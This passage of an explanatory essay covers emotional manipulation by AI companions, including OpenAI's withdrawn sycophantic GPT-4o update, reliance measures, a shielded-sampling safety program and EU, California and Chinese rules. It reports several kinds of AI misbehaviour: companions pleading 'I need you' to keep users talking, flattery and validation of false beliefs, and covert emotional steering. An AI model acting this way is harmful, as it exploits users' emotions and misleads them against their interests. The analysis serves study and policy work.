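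The evidence is against the view that disclosure solves the problem because nobody who knows she is talking to a machine can believe it loves her. In the experiment with Jessie, many participants took care not to offend it, although the researchers had told them they would be talking to an AI companion. Knox and colleagues reproduce a post by a Replika user who wrote, "I know this is an AI, a program", but still worried about what would become of the companion if they could no longer talk to it. Other Replika users have described guilt at "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. Ifländer and colleagues argue more generally that a factual notice can hardly correct an emotional state.

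A notice about the app's aims might do more. As users say goodbye, the app could tell them that it earns more when they stay longer. This would at least reveal an incentive they cannot see, but whether it works would still need testing.

Another reply is that being comforted has value even if the comforter feels nothing. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier finding that AI companions reduce loneliness because users feel heard. Kirk and colleagues argue that these relationships are significant mainly because of how the user perceives them, and that whether the AI feels anything in return is largely irrelevant. But an agent can make a user feel heard by describing her problem accurately and remembering it the next week, without making false claims about itself. The benefit is therefore a strong reason to keep empathic language, but it does little to justify an agent saying "I need you".

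The case for empathic AI is strongest for people who have nobody else to listen to them, since a chatbot never loses patience. But that patience can also make a chatbot addictive. Kirk and colleagues quote a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot and wrote that it "will never get tired". He also wrote that he had chatted for hours without a break and begun to feel addicted.

### Coldness and calibration

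Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that removing a system's warmth to keep it from trapping people would be a mistake, because a colder system is unsafe in a different way. If someone is distressed partly because others don't believe her, a reply that doesn't acknowledge her experience can hurt her again. The four-week trial that varied how strongly a model sought a relationship provides some evidence for this, since people who said goodbye to the coldest version were the most likely to feel worse afterwards.

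Xu and colleagues also argue that removing empathic phrases does not address the cause of the harm, which builds up over many exchanges. A system that offers practical options in a neutral tone could foster the same dependence as a warm one if it is available without limit. They predict that people denied warmth on regulated services will move to unregulated ones. This is plausible, but they present no data on it.

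They propose calibrating empathy instead of minimising it, so that it fits the situation, stays honest and directs the user towards other people. The right calibration depends on the situation, not on whether the user belongs to a group such as the elderly. The woman applying for a payday loan might appear on no list of vulnerable people, but she became vulnerable the morning she lost her job. Xu and colleagues describe five kinds of situation, which can overlap:

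| What is at risk | How empathy can do harm | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | Soothing delays the call for help | Interrupt and state the urgency plainly |
| Control of emotion | Repeated reassurance increases the demand for it | Acknowledge the feeling without amplifying it |
| Sound beliefs | Sympathy seems to confirm a false belief | Separate the feeling from the facts |
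| Independent decisions | Warmth makes one option feel like the caring one | Keep the alternatives visible |
| Human relationships | The companion becomes the user's main outlet | Avoid claims of exclusivity, and never penalise leaving |

The last row rules out the needy reply. The row on decisions applies even to the compassionate agent that steers the woman away from the loan. The agent may tell her what the loan will cost, but it should not present the landlord's extension as what someone who cares about her would choose.

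Xu and colleagues understate a problem with their proposal. They want systems to detect attachment as it forms across many conversations, but also to discard each assessment of a user when the situation ends, so that no user is permanently labeled. Without earlier assessments, a system will have difficulty detecting a pattern that takes months to develop. Calibration also depends on the same emotional inference that a manipulator would use, and Xu and colleagues concede that current systems cannot reliably do what they ask. However, some of their rules require no inference. A developer can forbid an agent from using endearments with any user, claiming that only it understands the user, or making the user feel guilty for leaving, without making the agent cold.

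### Can a good outcome excuse covert influence?

Xu and colleagues say that an agent should not manipulate people's beliefs even for good ends, but they also want it to detect a user's growing attachment and "intervene gently". If the agent makes itself duller so that a lonely man will phone his brother, and doesn't tell him, it is influencing him through his emotions without his knowledge. To follow the rule against manipulation, it would have to tell him what it was doing.

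El-Sayed and colleagues report a less absolute view from the philosopher Robert Noggle, who holds that manipulation is always a wrong but that other considerations can sometimes outweigh it. Suppose the woman who has saved up pills says goodbye, and the app's "Please don't leave, I need you!" keeps her talking until her sister arrives. It would be absurd to wish that the app had let her go. But her safety justifies the manipulation only if honesty would probably have failed. The app could have told her that what she said about the pills was serious and asked her to stay while she called someone. If that appeal had a similar chance of success, the good outcome does not justify the dishonest one.

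Everyday cases rarely meet that condition. A chatbot could frighten the woman out of the payday loan by exaggerating what the lender might do. She would probably be better off this month, but she would have learned nothing true about loans and could not have checked whether the chatbot was right about her. She might have had a good reason to borrow that it didn't know about. A developer who permits such tactics permits them in millions of conversations, including those where the agent misjudges what is good for someone, and the developer may profit from that judgement.

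Emotional pressure can stop being manipulative when the user consents to it. Someone who wants to be pushed might ask a fitness app to make her feel guilty when she skips a run. She knows what the app is doing, chose it for her own purposes and can turn it off, so the influence isn't covert. By contrast, the woman who said goodnight to her AI companion had not asked it to make leaving harder.

The app can still be harming her even if she is less lonely with it than without it. Knox and colleagues judge harm against both a world without the companion and one with a more responsibly designed companion. A more responsibly designed version of the app would give her the same comfort during the day without keeping her from going to bed.

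## Which designs and rules aim to keep the support and limit the influence?

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the model passed its tests.

### The April 2025 withdrawal

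During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and gives no results from removing the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much the buttons contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

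Before the release, the model did well in automated tests and a small group of trial users liked it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI gave the trial users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model, and it later said this was "the wrong call".

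Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to rate agreeable advice highly, so a trial that measures what users like can favour a sycophantic model. OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good.

### Measures against emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI reported results for a version of GPT-5 that it had trained to encourage contact with other people. For instance, when a user says she prefers talking to AI, the model should thank her but add that it can't replace the people in her life. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three measurements of how often replies to emotionally reliant users met the company's standard.

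| What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated failures in real use | GPT-5, August 2025 | About 80% fewer |
| Automated scores on over 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5, August 2025 | 97% met the standard, up from 50% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 507 replies | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |

The automated scores imply that failures on the difficult conversations fell by about 94%, more than twice the fall that clinicians found. The automated scores compare the new model with the August version, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. This makes the gap harder to explain, because OpenAI had already described the August version as better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance. The two sets of conversations may have differed in difficulty, or the automated grader may have been more lenient. Clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of ratings, so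 a score of 97% mainly shows that the model follows OpenAI's definition of a good reply.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 750,000 of the 500 million weekly users it had reported that April. None of the three measurements followed users over time, so they don't show whether anyone became less dependent.

Other measures change the product around the model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering. In 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can consult in later conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the summaries improved safe responses across conversations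 by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and 52% in cases of harm to others, but doesn't specify whether these are relative gains or percentage points.

The summaries expire after a limited time, which is one compromise between noticing a pattern and labelling a user permanently. They cover suicide, self-harm and violence but not emotional reliance, which may not produce any single alarming message to summarise.

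OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model should not encourage relationships that are exclusive or foster dependency, whatever the user's age. With users believed to be under 18, it should also not engage in romantic roleplay or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of emotional reliance for this age group. The test uses deliberately difficult cases, so its scores don't estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use.

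### Warmth, honesty and engagement in the behaviour documents

OpenAI publishes its intentions for its models in the Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This would rule out training a model to plead with users to stay when they say goodnight. However, OpenAI still decides which time is beneficial, and outsiders can't easily check what a company optimises for.

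The Model Spec makes both tone and truthfulness defaults. A model may adjust its tone to the context without being asked, but only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness. If the woman with the loan application is panicking, the model may become gentler, but it may not understate the interest because she sounds fragile. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models broke a rule of this kind when they made more errors with sad users.

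A default also gives less protection than a fixed limit, because a company that builds a companion on OpenAI's model can change the tone. OpenAI says the Model Spec partly describes a target, usually zero to three months ahead of how its models behave now, and that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the spec.

Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend improves their lives, not because they feel compelled to. Claude may give emotional support while showing that it cares whether the person has other support. The constitution rules out even white lies and permits appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant, which would exclude "I need you" but allow an honest warning about debt. Like the Model Spec, it describes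 intended behaviour, so tests are needed to show whether Claude behaves this way.

The remedies researchers propose also change the model's manner, through adaptive tone, training on disagreeable users or calibrated empathy. A different approach adds a program that tracks the relationship and limits the kinds of reply the model may give.

### Shielded trajectory sampling

Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, designed such a program. It assumes that a user's relationship with a chatbot is always at one of five stages:

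- **Stage 0:** using it as a tool.
- **Stage 1:** attributing thoughts and feelings to it.
- **Stage 2:** adapting one's behaviour to its social role.
- **Stage 3:** emotional attachment that extends into daily life.
- **Stage 4:** replacing human relationships with it, which counts as harm.

The program can't observe the stage directly, so it works as follows:

1. A small language model checks the user's message for four cues: treating the chatbot as having an inner life, treating it as a social partner, disclosing something vulnerable, and putting it in the place of other people.
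2. The program updates its estimate of how probable each stage is. It does this under three models of the user, which differ in how readily the person becomes attached or recovers and in how the program reads the cues.
3. It considers five kinds of reply: reinforcing companionship, validating the user, keeping to the task, challenging a claim, and directing the user towards other people.
4. It rules out any kind of reply that leaves no sufficiently safe way to continue the conversation.
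5. It chooses one of the remaining kinds, a language model writes the reply, and the process starts again with the user's next message.

The safety check in step 4 applies to a plan, written ρ, which is a sequence of reply types for the next few turns. A plan passes if

min_θ P_θ(no harm in the next 8 turns | ρ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ stands for a model of the user, and δ is the highest acceptable risk. Suppose δ is 5% and the user seems to be at stage 3. Even if the program reinforces companionship now and uses its most protective replies afterwards, the chance of avoiding stage 4, the harmful stage, might be 97%, 96% and 93% under the three models (these numbers are invented). The lowest is below 95%, so the program rules out reinforcing companionship, even if that reply would have looked harmless by itself. It therefore intervenes before the user reaches stage 4.

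To choose among the remaining replies, the program gives each plan that passes a weight:

weight = P(no harm) × exp(total usefulness)

It then adds up the weights of all plans that begin with the same kind of reply and picks the kind with the largest total. There are 78,125 possible seven-turn plans, so Picano and Niyato train a neural network in advance to estimate the totals.

The result depends heavily on the usefulness scores, which the researchers set themselves. Reinforcing companionship scores 1.00, validating 0.80, keeping to the task 0.60, challenging 0.45 and directing the user to other people 0.25. Among plans that pass the safety check, usefulness affects the weight much more than any remaining difference in risk. For example, validating twice has a 96% chance of avoiding harm and a weight of 0.96 × exp(1.6) = 4.75, while directing the user to other people twice has a 99% chance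 of avoiding harm and a weight of 0.99 × exp(0.5) = 1.63.

Reinforcing companionship is probably not the most useful thing a chatbot can do. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, people rated relationship-seeking models as no more helpful than relationship-avoiding ones and ended up no healthier. The scores also don't depend on what the user needs, so directing a user to other people counts as the least useful reply even when she has just asked how to make up with her sister.

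### Tests on simulated users

Picano and Niyato tested the program on 600 simulated conversations of 30 turns each, divided equally among users with low, medium and high susceptibility to attachment. The table shows results for two-turn plans with δ at 5%. Harm means the user reached stage 4 at any point.

| How the chatbot chose its replies | Conversations with harm (%) | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|
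| Always the reply scored most useful | 99.8 | 1.00 |
| Mostly reinforcing or validating | 67.7 | 0.76 |
| Stepping in when signs of crisis appear | 4.3 | 0.67 |
| Filter based on the latest message | 2.7 | 0.67 |
| Filter that remembers the conversation | 3.3 | 0.68 |
| Shielded trajectory sampling | 2.7 | 0.67 |

In this setting, planning ahead did no better than a filter that judged only the latest message. Planning helped much more when the researchers halved the effect of directing users to other people, which made attachment harder to reverse. Harm then rose to 17.8% with the filter that remembers the conversation but stayed at 2.7% with shielded trajectory sampling, and the two methods had almost the same average usefulness. Whether planning is worthwhile therefore depends on how easily real people recover from attachment, which nobody has measured.

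Other parts of the simulation rest on weak evidence. Picano and Niyato assumed a 6% chance that a neutral reply moves an average user up a stage, because the literature gives no figure. They assumed that a reinforcing reply makes this 7.4 times as likely, citing the study of chat logs from 19 people who came to harm. But that study reports that a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest after the user had done so, which is a different quantity. Language models wrote the 1,500 messages used to calibrate the cues. The researchers checked cue detection on 177 real messages, but no real user talked to the system, and they say the system still needs validation on long-term records.

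The 5% limit also applies only to the next eight turns, and the program recalculates it at every turn, so it doesn't limit the risk over a whole relationship. If each evening's 30 turns carried an independent 2.7% risk of harm, 56% of users would reach stage 4 within 30 evenings. A developer who wanted to protect someone for a year would need a limit that accounts for risks already taken.

### A release test with more than one neutral question

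Before releasing a model, a developer could test the same facts in different emotional conditions. Suppose a lender charges £15 for every £100 borrowed for two weeks. A neutral question would ask for the yearly rate, which is 390% without compounding. The test would vary three things:

- **Emotion:** the user is calm or frightened.
- **Belief:** she states no belief, or she says that the rate must be 15% a year.
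- **Length:** the question comes in the first message, after 40 messages, or after two weeks of daily conversations.

Together these make 12 conditions, and each can expose a different failure.

| Condition | Failure it could expose |
|---|---|
| Calm, no stated belief, first message | The model can't work out the rate |
| Calm, false belief | It agrees to avoid contradicting her |
| Frightened, no stated belief | It comforts her without giving the figure |
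| Frightened, false belief | It confirms the 15% because that will calm her |
| Any of these after a long conversation | It becomes more agreeable, or stops correcting her |

A single neutral question covers only the first row of the table. With Llama-8B, for instance, Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm training caused harm mainly when users were sad or mistaken, so a neutral question would have missed almost all of it.

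The long conversations need a control, because a model may lose track of any long text. Some should cover neutral topics such as recipes, and others of the same length should provide emotional support. If errors rise only after the emotional support, length alone is not the cause. The developer should also run some long conversations from a fixed script, so that every model gets the same history, and others with a simulated user who reacts to the model, which can reveal a pattern that the model itself creates. OpenAI has said that its safeguards need strengthening in long conversations.

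Graders should score accuracy, practical help and acknowledgement of feelings separately, so that a kind reply can't make up for a wrong figure. At the end, the user should say goodbye to test whether the model tries to keep her talking. With 500 questions in each condition and an error rate near 20%, the margin of error on a difference between two conditions would be about 5 percentage points. The developer should decide in advance which results would block the release, since OpenAI's managers had to weigh testers' doubts against popularity after the results were in.

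### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Three of the bans relate to emotional influence.

The ban on manipulation covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. A regulator must show that the technique appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision and led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that this caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The regulator does not have to prove that the company meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. A lender's chatbot that used false threats to frighten the woman into a ruinous loan could meet these conditions, but a companion that delayed someone's bedtime by half a minute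 almost certainly would not, because the harm is too small.

A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The regulator must again show that this materially distorted behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. Poverty could qualify, but loneliness, grief and brief periods of panic fit the list less clearly. Xu and colleagues object that lists of vulnerable groups can never be complete. They still accept age as a reason for extra protection, because a companion can shape a child's expectations of relationships in ways that aren't visible in the conversation.

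The EU ban on emotion recognition forbids inferring people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and requires no proof of harm. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inference from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that detects panic in typed words, even in an office. Emotion recognition from biometric data elsewhere, such as by an AI companion that listens to a user's voice at home, is classed as high-risk rather than banned, and the main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

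### California's companion-chatbot law

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service or productivity, as well as some video-game characters and voice-controlled speakers.

The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. It must maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referral to a crisis service. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, the operator must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report on its crisis referrals.

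People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They must prove that the operator broke one of these duties; showing that the chatbot was bad for them is not enough. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that part. An app that meets the disclosure and crisis requirements can therefore still send the needy reply to a goodnight without breaching the law's main duties. The experiment with Jessie suggested that disclosure may also do little to weaken the effect of such a reply.

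### China's rules on human-like interaction

China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect in July 2026. A draft published by the Cyberspace Administration of China in December 2025 covered services to the public that simulate human personality and communication and interact emotionally with users through text, images, sound or video. The final rules may differ in detail.

The draft prohibited emotional manipulation that harms users' mental health, and it barred providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or cause addiction. It also required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, to intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction, and to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Providers had to offer an easy way to leave and could not obstruct users who wanted to go. This last rule is the most relevant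 to manipulative goodbyes. A regulator could check compliance with an audit like De Freitas and colleagues', without proving that users were harmed.

Other duties would be harder to enforce. A provider can deny that it aimed to cause addiction, and assessing dependence requires it to monitor its users' private feelings.

### Harm from acceptable replies

None of these laws easily addresses the case of a woman who talks to a chatbot every night for a year and ends up confiding in nobody else, even though every reply was acceptable. At 15 minutes a night, she would spend about 91 hours with it without triggering a reminder set to appear after two or three hours of use.

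The AI Act's introductory text mentions harm that accumulates over time, so a regulator could consider the year as a whole. But the regulator would still have to identify a manipulative technique or an exploited vulnerability and show that it changed her behaviour. She would have no claim under California's law if the operator had disclosed that the companion was an AI and maintained its crisis procedure. The duty to assess dependence in China's draft fits her case best, because it concerns the user's condition and applies even if no single reply was bad. It would protect her only if the provider noticed her growing dependence and responded effectively.

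Better evidence could make such duties easier to enforce. Companies already compare versions of a model by giving them to different groups of users. A regulator could require them to assign some of those groups at random, keep each on one version for six months, and ask users about their sleep, their friendships and how hard it would be to stop using the model. If one version left people more isolated than another, the company would have evidence of harm even if reviewers found nothing wrong with any single reply.
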